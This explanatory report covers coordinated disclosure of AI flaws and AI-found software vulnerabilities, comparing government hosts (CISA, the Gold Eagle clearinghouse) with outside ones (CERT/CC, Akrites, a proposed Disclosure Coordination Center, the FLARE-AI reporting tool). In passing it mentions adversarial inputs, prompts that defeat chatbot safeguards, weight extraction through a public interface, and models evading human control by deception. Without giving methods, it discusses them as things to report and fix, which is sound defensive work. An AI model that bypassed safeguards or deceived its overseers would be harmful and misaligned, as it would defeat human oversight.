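# Government-hosted and non-governmental coordinators for AI vulnerability disclosure

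## What a disclosure coordinator does and what it means to host one

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program, a device or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. Whoever finds one usually cannot fix it, because the code belongs to somebody else, and publishing the details immediately would inform attackers as well as defenders. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the supplier (whoever makes or maintains the software), and publication follows once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The two often manage this themselves. When they can't, a coordinator may step in as a third party to receive the report, validate it, notify every affected supplier and arrange when to publish.

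Two American organisations do a good deal of this work. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded unit of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran its own disclosure program on CERT/CC's case platform from 2020 until September 2026, when it moved the program to a platform it hosts itself. In July 2026 the White House opened Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for security holes that AI models discover. The government now does more of this work itself than it did a year ago, and people disagree about whether it should.

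### From discovery to publication

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) summarises the process as follows: someone finds a vulnerability, then keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The order is loose, and CERT/CC notes that a phase can recur within one case, for instance because each new recipient has to validate the report for itself.

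The finder discovers the flaw, writes it up, ideally with a minimal demonstration, and sends the report to the supplier or to a coordinator. The recipient then tries to confirm that the flaw exists and decides how urgent it is. A coordinator also has to remove duplicates at this point. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* starts with a collection step, in which CISA compares each new report with those it already holds before cataloguing it. Without that check, two people who found the same flaw could set off two rounds of notices to the same supplier, possibly with different publication dates.

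Next the coordinator works out whom to notify, which depends on how the flawed code spreads. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* distinguishes two kinds of supply chain. In a vertical chain, one supplier writes the fix and many others must add it to their products, as tends to happen with software libraries. In a horizontal chain, many suppliers must each change their own product independently, as often happens with a flaw in a network protocol. Once notified, the suppliers write a patch, or a workaround if they can't, and the reporter can check that it works.

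All this happens under an embargo, a period in which the people involved keep the flaw secret. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued a guide for suppliers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The agencies warn that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. CERT/CC goes further and advises shortening the embargo in large cases. Any coordinator, whoever hosts it, therefore has the least time to work in secret on cases with dozens of suppliers, where coordination is needed most.

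Publication normally means an advisory plus an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. Far more users install a patch when the supplier clearly describes the vulnerability than when it fixes the vulnerability without announcing it. Publication is also a coordinator's main way to put pressure on a supplier. If a supplier does not answer, or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, with or without a patch.

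CISA and CERT/CC order the final steps differently. CERT/CC puts deployment, when users install the fix, after public awareness. CISA puts "application of mitigations" before disclosure so that affected users can protect themselves first. That head start is useful to a power company or a hospital, but it also means more people know about the flaw before the public does.

### When a finder needs a third party

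CERT/CC publishes the conditions it weighs when deciding whether to take a case, and there are six:

- The supplier has not replied in a reasonable time, typically about two weeks, or has stopped communicating.
- The supplier has fixed a critical problem without clearly documenting the fix.
- The flaw affects several suppliers, which would be hard for one person to coordinate.
- The flaw could cause extensive national or worldwide damage, as with a fault in the protocols that translate internet names into addresses or keep computers' clocks in step.
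- The finder and the supplier would benefit from mediation.
- The finder wants to stay anonymous.

Besides dealing with bad temper, a coordinator mediates when finders and suppliers disagree about whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour, whether it matters for security, how much detail to publish, and whether a deadline should move. The coordinator's usefulness in these disputes depends on what CERT/CC calls its "relative neutrality", which is one reason it matters who hosts the coordinator.

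Some finders run out of time because a case can drag on. CERT/CC tells them that they may submit a report and take no further part, which many suppliers are happy to accept. It also says that coordinators are short of capacity and have to choose among cases, so a finder who meets one of the six conditions has good reason to ask for help but may not get it.

### Inside a shared case

Since 2020 CERT/CC has run its cases on a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC wanted all the parties to a case in a shared discussion, so that suppliers in a large case could talk to each other directly instead of sending every message through the coordinator.

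CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes the steps. A reporter fills in a form and receives a tracking number, and the report is "pending" while the coordinators decide whether to accept it. They can ask the reporter questions during that time. If they open a case, they add the suppliers they think are affected, and each supplier gets an email. A supplier that hears of the case from somebody else can ask to join. Everyone in the case reads and writes in a single discussion, under a post that the coordinators pin to the top. Each supplier marks its product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and may add a statement. The coordinators approve these entries and usually circulate a draft of the public note for comment before the expected publication date.

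Coordinators have to manage access to cases carefully. Everyone in a case can read the whole discussion, and according to CERT/CC, a supplier who joins late can also read the earlier messages. Participants can exchange private messages only with CERT/CC, not with one another. CERT/CC has two people check any request from an unfamiliar user to join a supplier's group. Reporters can remain anonymous by using an account that does not identify them, though CISA warns that anonymity limits how far they can engage.

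The host's analysts see more than any participant does, including reports that never became cases, private messages and every open discussion. This gives the host a standing collection of unfixed flaws. VINCE has only one coordinator role, which CERT/CC fills. Staff from another coordination team can join a case as participants, but they do not run it.

### Two meanings of "AI vulnerability disclosure"

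People use "AI vulnerability disclosure" to mean disclosing either AI flaws, which are weaknesses in an AI model or system, or AI-found vulnerabilities, which are security holes that an AI model discovered in ordinary software. Both strain the process above, but at different points.

CERT/CC faced a hard case when it published a note on a flaw in image classifiers and similar models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can make small, deliberate changes to an input and cause any such classifier to mislabel it. The weakness lies in the training method, so it carries over from one model to the next, and the coordinator has no obvious party to notify. As CERT/CC points out, the inventors of the algorithm could write another paper, but that would not fix deployed systems. The developers who built products on it could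 perhaps do something, but nobody has a list of them, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a given product contains such a model. The case resembles a horizontal supply chain in which the vendors are unknown. CERT/CC concludes that the traditional approach, which treats the supplier as the party best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some AI flaws.

AI-found vulnerabilities don't raise this puzzle, because a coordinator can handle them much as one would have in 1995. One example is a flaw in go-jose, an open-source library that programs use to check digitally signed messages. Under certain conditions, the library accepted a forged signature when the message carried a malformed key. The library's maintainers can write a patch, and the products that depend on it can then update.

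The problem is the number of bugs. The go-jose hole is one entry in *Issues found*, a running tally by Trail of Bits, a security company that uses AI to look for bugs in open-source projects. In August 2026 the tally listed 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases, with a peak of 224 on a single day in June. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 had a proposed fix waiting. The remaining 1,357, about two thirds, had neither. Not all of those are open holes, since the total includes reports that reviewers closed during triage. Even so, the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to checking and repairing them, which still depends largely on people. The CVE list is under the same pressure, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes the agency's attempt to raise the quality of the entries while their number surges.

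A coordinator that handles many reports well may be of little use for a flaw with no clear owner. The new institutions of 2026 lean towards handling many reports. CISA lists AI among the technologies its program covers, but it describes its new platform as a tool for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID" (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). A flaw that lets a clever prompt draw dangerous answers from a model may never qualify for a CVE ID.

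### Who pays, who operates, who holds the data, who has legal power

Calling a coordinator "governmental" can mean that the government pays for it, that government staff operate it, that government systems store its reports, or that it has statutory powers. Here, "host" means the body that operates the coordinator and holds its reports, which may not be the body that pays for it.

One organization can sponsor a coordinator's platform while another hosts it, as when CISA sponsored VINCE and Carnegie Mellon hosted it. CISA took over ownership, sponsorship and management with the replacement, VINCE-NT, which went live on September 17, 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*. Active CISA cases move to VINCE-NT, but inactive ones stay on the old system, so the university still holds the agency's past casework. According to the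 notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, which is marked "Sponsored by CISA," anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT since November 17, but reporters may still go to CERT/CC through the old portal.

Gold Eagle is harder to classify. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) says it draws on the government's existing authorities and resources. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that at the launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By August CISA had explained part of the arrangement. Gold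 Eagle takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases on CISA's case platform, ExecutiveGov reported. That platform was then still VINCE, so for a few weeks reports submitted to a federal program went into a system hosted at a university.

The CVE program names flaws and publishes records of them. It is not a coordinator, although the debate often treats it as one. CISA sponsors the program and directs it with a board and MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government. Numbering authorities, many of which are suppliers, label the flaws. CISA counted 453 of these authorities in a statement on its sponsorship.

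In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced Akrites, a coordinator with no government host. It would have a shared response team and a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. Its members supply the engineers and the money. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the platform was due to start work in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Akrites is independent of government, but it depends on companies that find flaws and also ship software containing them.

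| | Who pays | Who operates | Who holds unpublished reports | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Federal government, from existing resources | Treasury, with CISA and other agencies | Federal agencies; qualifying reports go on to CISA's case platform | Existing federal authorities; it does not order fixes |
| VINCE-NT | CISA | CISA | CISA | CISA's statutory authority to receive reports and coordinate disclosure |
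| CERT/CC | Federal government, with CISA as sponsor | Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | CERT/CC, including CISA's inactive cases | None of its own |
| CVE program | CISA as sponsor | MITRE, CISA and a board, with numbering authorities | Suppliers and other numbering authorities; the list itself is public | None beyond the program's own rules |
| Independent nonprofit (Akrites) | Members | Shared response team under the Linux Foundation | The response team | None |

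The last column varies less than one might expect, given that some hosts are government agencies. The law gives CISA broad authority to receive information about vulnerabilities relevant to critical infrastructure, and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set procedures for coordinating disclosure. As the agency describes them, those provisions don't require private suppliers to fix anything. Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Every host in the table, federal or not, depends on people choosing to report flaws to it.

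The three positions in the debate combine these roles differently. The first would put the coordinator inside the US government, with federal agencies funding it, operating it and holding the reports. The second would put it in a nonprofit or industry body that no agency runs or funds. The third would keep the federal funding but have an outside body operate the coordinator and hold the reports, as at CERT/CC. Supporters of these positions disagree first about whether finders will trust the host with unfixed flaws. The success of Gold Eagle itself depends on that trust, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Supporters also disagree about how much legal authority and protection a coordinator needs, who can keep it funded and staffed from year to year, whether a body built around CVE numbers can handle flaws specific to AI models, and whether the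 choice of host affects how quickly flaws are fixed.

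## The case for a coordinator inside the US government

Supporters of a federal coordinator argue that the government has a duty to protect the public. If a flaw could cut off electricity or help somebody build a weapon, the government will have to deal with the consequences, so they say it should hear about the flaw early and run the office that organises the response. They also point to the government's knowledge of attackers, its reach into important networks and its power to act on a report.

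A technical report can show that a flaw is serious, but not who is likely to exploit it. Federal agencies have some idea which industries foreign governments are spying on, which systems they hope to sabotage and which sectors criminal gangs have recently turned to. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, pointed out in August 2026 that a government clearinghouse could use this knowledge to help developers decide what to patch first. Much of this knowledge is classified. An outside coordinator can ask for a briefing, but an agency that already has the intelligence can give a flaw higher priority without revealing its sources.

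The government also owns many of the computers that need patching. CISA can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. It has less authority outside the federal government, where small operators may need its help most. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO that sharing what AI models discover would help local governments and other small operators that can't find and respond to flaws on their own.

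An agency can act on a report by signing a contract, funding a repair or restricting an export, where a nonprofit would have to persuade somebody else to act. The government can also force a company to withdraw a model, which no nonprofit can do. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record. But a company with a worrying test result might hesitate to report it to a government that had just done this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress may want to consider how such interventions affect industry compliance.

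### The 2024 proposal for dual-use capabilities

Two years before Gold Eagle, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed plan for a federal coordinator. The plan applies the structure of coordinated vulnerability disclosure to dual-use capabilities instead of bugs. A dual-use capability is high performance at a task that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a novice to make a chemical weapon, finding and exploiting software holes automatically, or evading human control by deception. The same skill may also be useful for defence. Often no single supplier can issue a patch, so the plan replaces suppliers with "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies able to act on the threat.

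O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation.** Robust tests did not exist, and experts did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous. The proposal assumes that testing will improve and does not try to solve this.
- **Reporting.** Several kinds of finder had reasons not to tell the government what they knew.
- **Coordination.** The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required some developers to report capabilities, but the system limited what the government could do with the information.
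- **Defence.** Nobody clearly owned certain risks, especially new ones such as models that act autonomously or deceive people.

The paper recommends that Congress place a coordinator within the government. A shorter memo based on it, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, for the role. BIS received the mandatory reports under Executive Order 14110. Its staff knew about AI and computer chips from their export work and had contacts at companies that rent out computing power. But BIS had not been assigned to coordinate, lacked the resources to do so, and shared little information with other agencies. The memo therefore recommends that Congress give BIS the role and fund it.

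In the memo's hypothetical example, an AI company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit security holes in simulated computer systems without human help. The company is worried about attacks on infrastructure, so it tells the BIS office, which sorts the report and sends it to CISA, the lead agency for that kind of threat. CISA confirms that the model can find certain holes in older systems, then signs a priority contract with the developer and with infrastructure companies so that they can regularly use the model to search those systems and patch what it finds.

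Other reports would go to other working groups, covering chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over a model. A lead agency would head each group, and companies and civil society would take part. The US AI Safety Institute, then a testing body within the Commerce Department, would take reports that didn't fit elsewhere. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

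The memo estimates that the coordinating office would initially need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 a report. It predicts that most early reports would come from five to ten companies. The office would have fewer reports to handle, and more staff for each, than disclosure coordinators do now that AI models find so many bugs.

The memo also acknowledges that its central office might not hear from the people it most needs. A company may keep quiet for fear of leaking trade secrets or attracting a regulator, and an independent researcher may publish a dangerous capability online instead of reporting it. The memo proposes compulsory reporting for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For everyone else, it recommends exemptions from public-records requests, protection for whistleblowers and, where needed, a legal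 shield like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

Compulsion would cover a handful of large developers but would not help with independent researchers. The memo also concedes that much of the expertise on advanced models lies outside government, and that agencies will need time to build their own. If Congress can't create a government office, the memo suggests an independent coordinator at MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as a workable second choice.

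### What became of the plan

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The memo had warned that a new administration might overturn the reporting rules, and their loss removed the main reason for choosing BIS.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, divides up the work that the 2024 plan would have given to one coordinator. Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, while Section 3 deals with the capabilities of AI models. Section 3 orders a classified testing process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service describes the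 order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security.

Most of the 2024 plan's subject matter is therefore gone. Section 3 covers cyber capabilities but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It sets up talks between developers and agencies but gives outside researchers no channel for reporting something alarming. The part of the plan that remains is the idea of a federal office that collects reports, sorts them and passes them to people who can act.

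Advances in the technology have since made the memo's hypothetical case realistic. The memo found "no immediate concern" in the models of its day and called for a lean system that could work as a fire alarm. By the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior White House official was calling the scale of AI-driven discovery a "step function change", according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

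### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA through the Pentagon, and CISA through the Department of Homeland Security. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators collaborate voluntarily. The deadline was July 2, and the White House announced the clearinghouse's launch on July 14.

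The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks:

1. Coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, so that different teams don't search the same software for the same flaws.
2. Discover vulnerabilities and validate them.
3. Coordinate and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches.

Coordinators usually wait for others to report vulnerabilities, but Gold Eagle also looks for them itself. Officials told reporters that the program would do this using closed models from leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Mythos. It focuses particularly on the open-source code on which much infrastructure depends.

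Official descriptions of how to submit reports have changed. At the launch, officials presented VINCE as the way to submit them, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could use it to send vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. A month later, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), CISA put Gold Eagle in front of VINCE as an additional reporting channel. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute gave Cybersecurity Dive a different description, in which VINCE takes in the large volume of AI-generated reports, ranks them using AI and delivers them to CERT/CC. CISA's move to its own platform in September makes it clearer who holds CISA's cases, but not who first reads a report meant for Gold Eagle.

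Gold Eagle sends validated, ranked information about flaws and how to fix them to software suppliers, system operators and federal agencies. At the launch, a senior official said that engineers from industry and government were triaging and fixing vulnerabilities together, while administrators were still building a way to distribute the details without leaks. Gold Eagle handles only some of the reports that CISA receives. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA tells people with an ordinary vulnerability to keep using its existing disclosure platform, and anyone reporting an attack in progress should use the separate incident channels.

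Gold Eagle launched without several rules that a finder would want to know. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists them: who takes part, how the program chooses software to test, how long participants may keep findings among themselves, and whether a supplier may warn customers outside the program. The last two matter because, if only participants get an early warning, a hospital outside the program could be running software that its competitors already know to be unsafe. The administration did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would join.

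The government has also not shown how much Gold Eagle does. The White House said in July that intake had begun but gave no figures. Jamison's August report and Wiley Rein's September briefing describe the program's functions but give no count of reports received, cases opened or patches distributed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, urged the administration to record a baseline at the start, including repair rates and time to patch. She argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that nobody will know whether the program helped without one.

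The program's funding and legal protections are also uncertain. Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that officials said the program relied on the 2015 information-sharing act, whose protections a stopgap measure extends only until December 11, 2026.

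### Which agency should be the host

People who agree that government should coordinate still disagree about which part of it. The 2024 memo compared BIS with three other offices:

- The **AI Safety Institute** would have had the most relevant expertise. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, so companies might have had fewer worries about telling it things.
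- **CISA** already ran an information-sharing system that involved most of the relevant agencies, and it had experience of working with companies. Its parent department also deals with terrorism and with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Working groups there could meet in private under an exemption from the law on federal advisory committees.
- The **Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies** could draw on the national laboratories, including classified test facilities, and on the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. It was much smaller than the others.

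Treasury was not on the list. Choosing it to run Gold Eagle has some logic, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented Gold Eagle partly as a way to protect the financial system. But the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted that Treasury had the expertise. Moussouris said that disclosure depends on trust, and that finders and suppliers had built that trust with CERT/CC over decades and had working relationships with CISA. She said Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships."

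*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that feeds vulnerabilities into Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. One bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury. The 2024 memo's point about the AI Safety Institute applies here in reverse, because the department with the closest ties to banks may also be the one whose scrutiny they least want.

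Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argues that Congress settled who should coordinate when it gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. The Trump administration then hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. "Restaff [CISA], rebuild the relationships," he told Cybersecurity Dive. Stamos also thinks the private sector is handling AI-found vulnerabilities well without a new clearinghouse, so he does not support government coordination in general. But his argument requires defenders of Gold Eagle to explain why a new lead agency is better than repairing CISA.

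They can reply that CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, and that the volume of reports has outgrown the old system regardless of who is in charge. CISA said that it needed additional tools, which answers the complaint about creating a new one. The complaint about Treasury remains unanswered, because the official case includes no explanation of what Treasury contributes to handling a flaw in, say, a hospital's software. CISA is the stronger candidate on mission and working relationships, provided that somebody restores the staff and partnerships it has lost.

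An intelligence agency would know the most about attackers, but many finders would be reluctant to give an unfixed flaw to an agency that might want to exploit it. Under section 2(d), Treasury consults the NSA, among other bodies, so the clearinghouse can use some of the NSA's knowledge without being hosted there.

None of these agencies is clearly more secure than the others. In late November 2026 an intruder got into some systems at Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which took part of them offline. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, also noted recent breaches at the CIA and FBI, but did not connect any of them with Gold Eagle. Moussouris points to CISA access keys for Amazon cloud services that sat in a public code repository for six months. A collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target at any of these agencies.

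### If the coordinator can't order a patch

Critics say that Gold Eagle, which can't order fixes, doesn't do enough to get vulnerabilities fixed. Krell, a security practitioner, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance windows that repairs require. Security teams already had more repair work than they could finish, and AI is adding to it.

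Krell's own example suggests that compulsion would not solve the problem either. CISA keeps a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and federal agencies have mandatory deadlines for fixing them. According to Krell, agencies are missing those deadlines. This weakens both the complaint that Gold Eagle lacks the power to compel and the argument that a federal host can rely on its reach into federal networks.

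Defenders of a government role reply that a team with too much to fix most needs to know what to fix first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that validation is as useful as it was, because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. But he told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government." A warning can help even operators who can't install a patch, such as those running some custom-built industrial systems, because they can reduce the risk in other ways. A clearinghouse could also publicise fixes that users have written for old software versions that developers no longer support.

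Moussouris thinks central ranking has a limit. She counts at least two of the four criteria in BOD 26-04, a CISA directive on setting patch priorities, as specific to each organisation, so a hospital, a bank and a federal agency can't all follow the same order and always be right. Her objection is sound, but it applies to only part of the ranking. Every operator can use information about whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and which industries they are targeting, and few can gather it alone. A federal coordinator can supply that information and leave the final order to the people who run the systems, because only a given hospital knows how much damage a failure would do there.

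She also doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplicate scanning. It can keep its participants from duplicating one another's work, but researchers elsewhere will search whatever they like and report directly to the code's maintainers. She thinks stopping federal agencies from duplicating their own scans would be a more realistic gain.

Lorenc expects most finders to keep reporting to suppliers first and to turn to the clearinghouse "when you know something needs national coordination." This clearinghouse would be much smaller than the one the White House announced, but it would use what the government is best placed to add. It would handle a flaw in widely used software that foreign spies are already exploiting, for example, and could leave a routine bug in a small open-source project to its maintainers.

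## The case for a coordinator outside government

Supporters of an outside coordinator point out that the government also regulates some suppliers, prosecutes hackers and keeps some flaws secret so that its spies can use them. A finder who reports to one agency can't be sure that other agencies won't see the report. AI companies also know that the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. A nonprofit can't fine a supplier or prosecute a finder, and it doesn't gather intelligence. Investigators could still demand its files, but they would need a legal process to get what a government host would already hold.

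A second argument is that a coordinator outside government is more likely to get cooperation from other countries. Open-source maintainers live all over the world, and a foreign researcher who would report an unfixed flaw to a foundation may not want to send it to an American security agency. Governments are even more reluctant. According to Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, no country will send unpublished exploits for its own critical infrastructure through another country's pool. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, by contrast, has Sweden's Ericsson and Britain's Vodafone among its founding members. The argument is limited, however, because a foreign government may see little difference between an American agency and an American company that has to obey American law.

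Outside bodies can also start quickly and keep operating after a change of administration. Chainguard, Dan Lorenc's company, says its hub had been working for months before it announced the project in the summer of 2026. President Trump ended the Biden administration's AI reporting rules on his first day back in office, but a president can't dissolve a private foundation that way. Similar worries about relying on one government led members of the CVE program's board to set up the CVE Foundation in 2025. An outside coordinator depends instead on corporate members, who can also withdraw.

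### The Disclosure Coordination Center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a coordinator for AI flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that people outside AI companies find flaws the companies miss but have little legal protection, since a developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. These researchers also have no established way to tell everyone concerned. Many keep the flaw to themselves, and others report it to only one developer even though competitors' models have it too.

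Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable". Models trained on similar data or built on similar architectures tend to share weaknesses, as Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Like a fault in a network protocol, a transferable flaw needs a separate fix from each developer.

The group made three recommendations:

1. **Researchers should file a standard AI flaw report.** It identifies the system, the time, the policy that the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it. For bad outputs, it also gives their frequency across relevant prompts, since a model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it the tenth.
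2. **Developers should protect and reward researchers.** They would promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules, accept anonymous reports, and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security holes.
3. **Somebody should create a Disclosure Coordination Center** to receive the reports and pass them on.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several chatbots. She would send one report to the Center, which would work out who needs it. The recipients could include the models' developers, the companies that supplied training data, the sites that host or distribute the models, the makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. The Center would tell the public last, and if the flaw was sensitive, it would first set a period of secrecy and handle requests to extend it. Stanford HAI describes the Center as a kind of public clearinghouse, which would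 also let people see what developers had done about known flaws.

In this design, the government receives reports along with everyone else. But Longpre and Appel do not say who should host the Center or pay for it. A nonprofit, a university or CISA could run it. The legal threats they describe come mainly from developers, not prosecutors, and a government host might be better able than a nonprofit to deal with such threats. Their proposal is therefore a strong argument for a coordinator for AI flaws but only a weak one for keeping it outside government. In April 2025, the group was in talks with partners about a pilot. Some of its members next built a reporting tool that leaves the choice of host to the finder.

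### FLARE-AI, from form to recipient

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These included systems run by AI developers, by coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and by public databases of AI failures. Three of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. One OpenAI form had seven fields, whereas MITRE's had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, although recipients of reports said they needed that information to decide what was urgent.

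*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. That leaves the finder to notify them, and the paper says that telling a dozen organisations could mean a day or more of filling in forms.

The audit doesn't settle which kind of host treats finders better. Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, none of them a federal agency, ran the three systems that allowed anonymity. But most of the systems that didn't allow it were also outside government. And the CISA form in the audit was for reporting cyber incidents and is separate from the agency's vulnerability disclosure program.

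Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including CISA, CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by showing each reporter only the questions that apply. The form has eight steps, which work roughly like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI blocks the submission and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
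2. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow.
3. The reporter names the affected system and describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and up to 30 are available for things like severity, steps to reproduce the flaw and plans to publish it.
4. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that recipients' software can sort it. It can also convert the report for CERT/CC, CISA and several databases.
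5. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the contents. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it to nobody.

The paper's sample report describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. It lists a high severity rating, the reporter's intention to publish within 30 days, and two places for disclosure, OpenAI and a general flaw database.

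FLARE-AI's list of possible recipients includes both government and private bodies, so a finder who doesn't trust CISA can leave it out. FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports, so it does not have to secure a large collection of unfixed flaws.

Because FLARE-AI stores nothing, it can't compare a new report with earlier ones. Security researchers warned during the consultation that reports differing only slightly in the prompt could flood the system. FLARE-AI also only delivers reports, so somebody else has to validate them and coordinate the response, for example by getting five recipients to agree on one publication date. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one way to do this. Reports can go into VINCE, CERT/CC's case platform, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the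 affected developers.

FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures at launch, and their paper leaves the tool's effect on reporting rates to future research. The tool makes it easier to choose a host, but it is too early to say which hosts finders choose.

### The industry hubs of 2026

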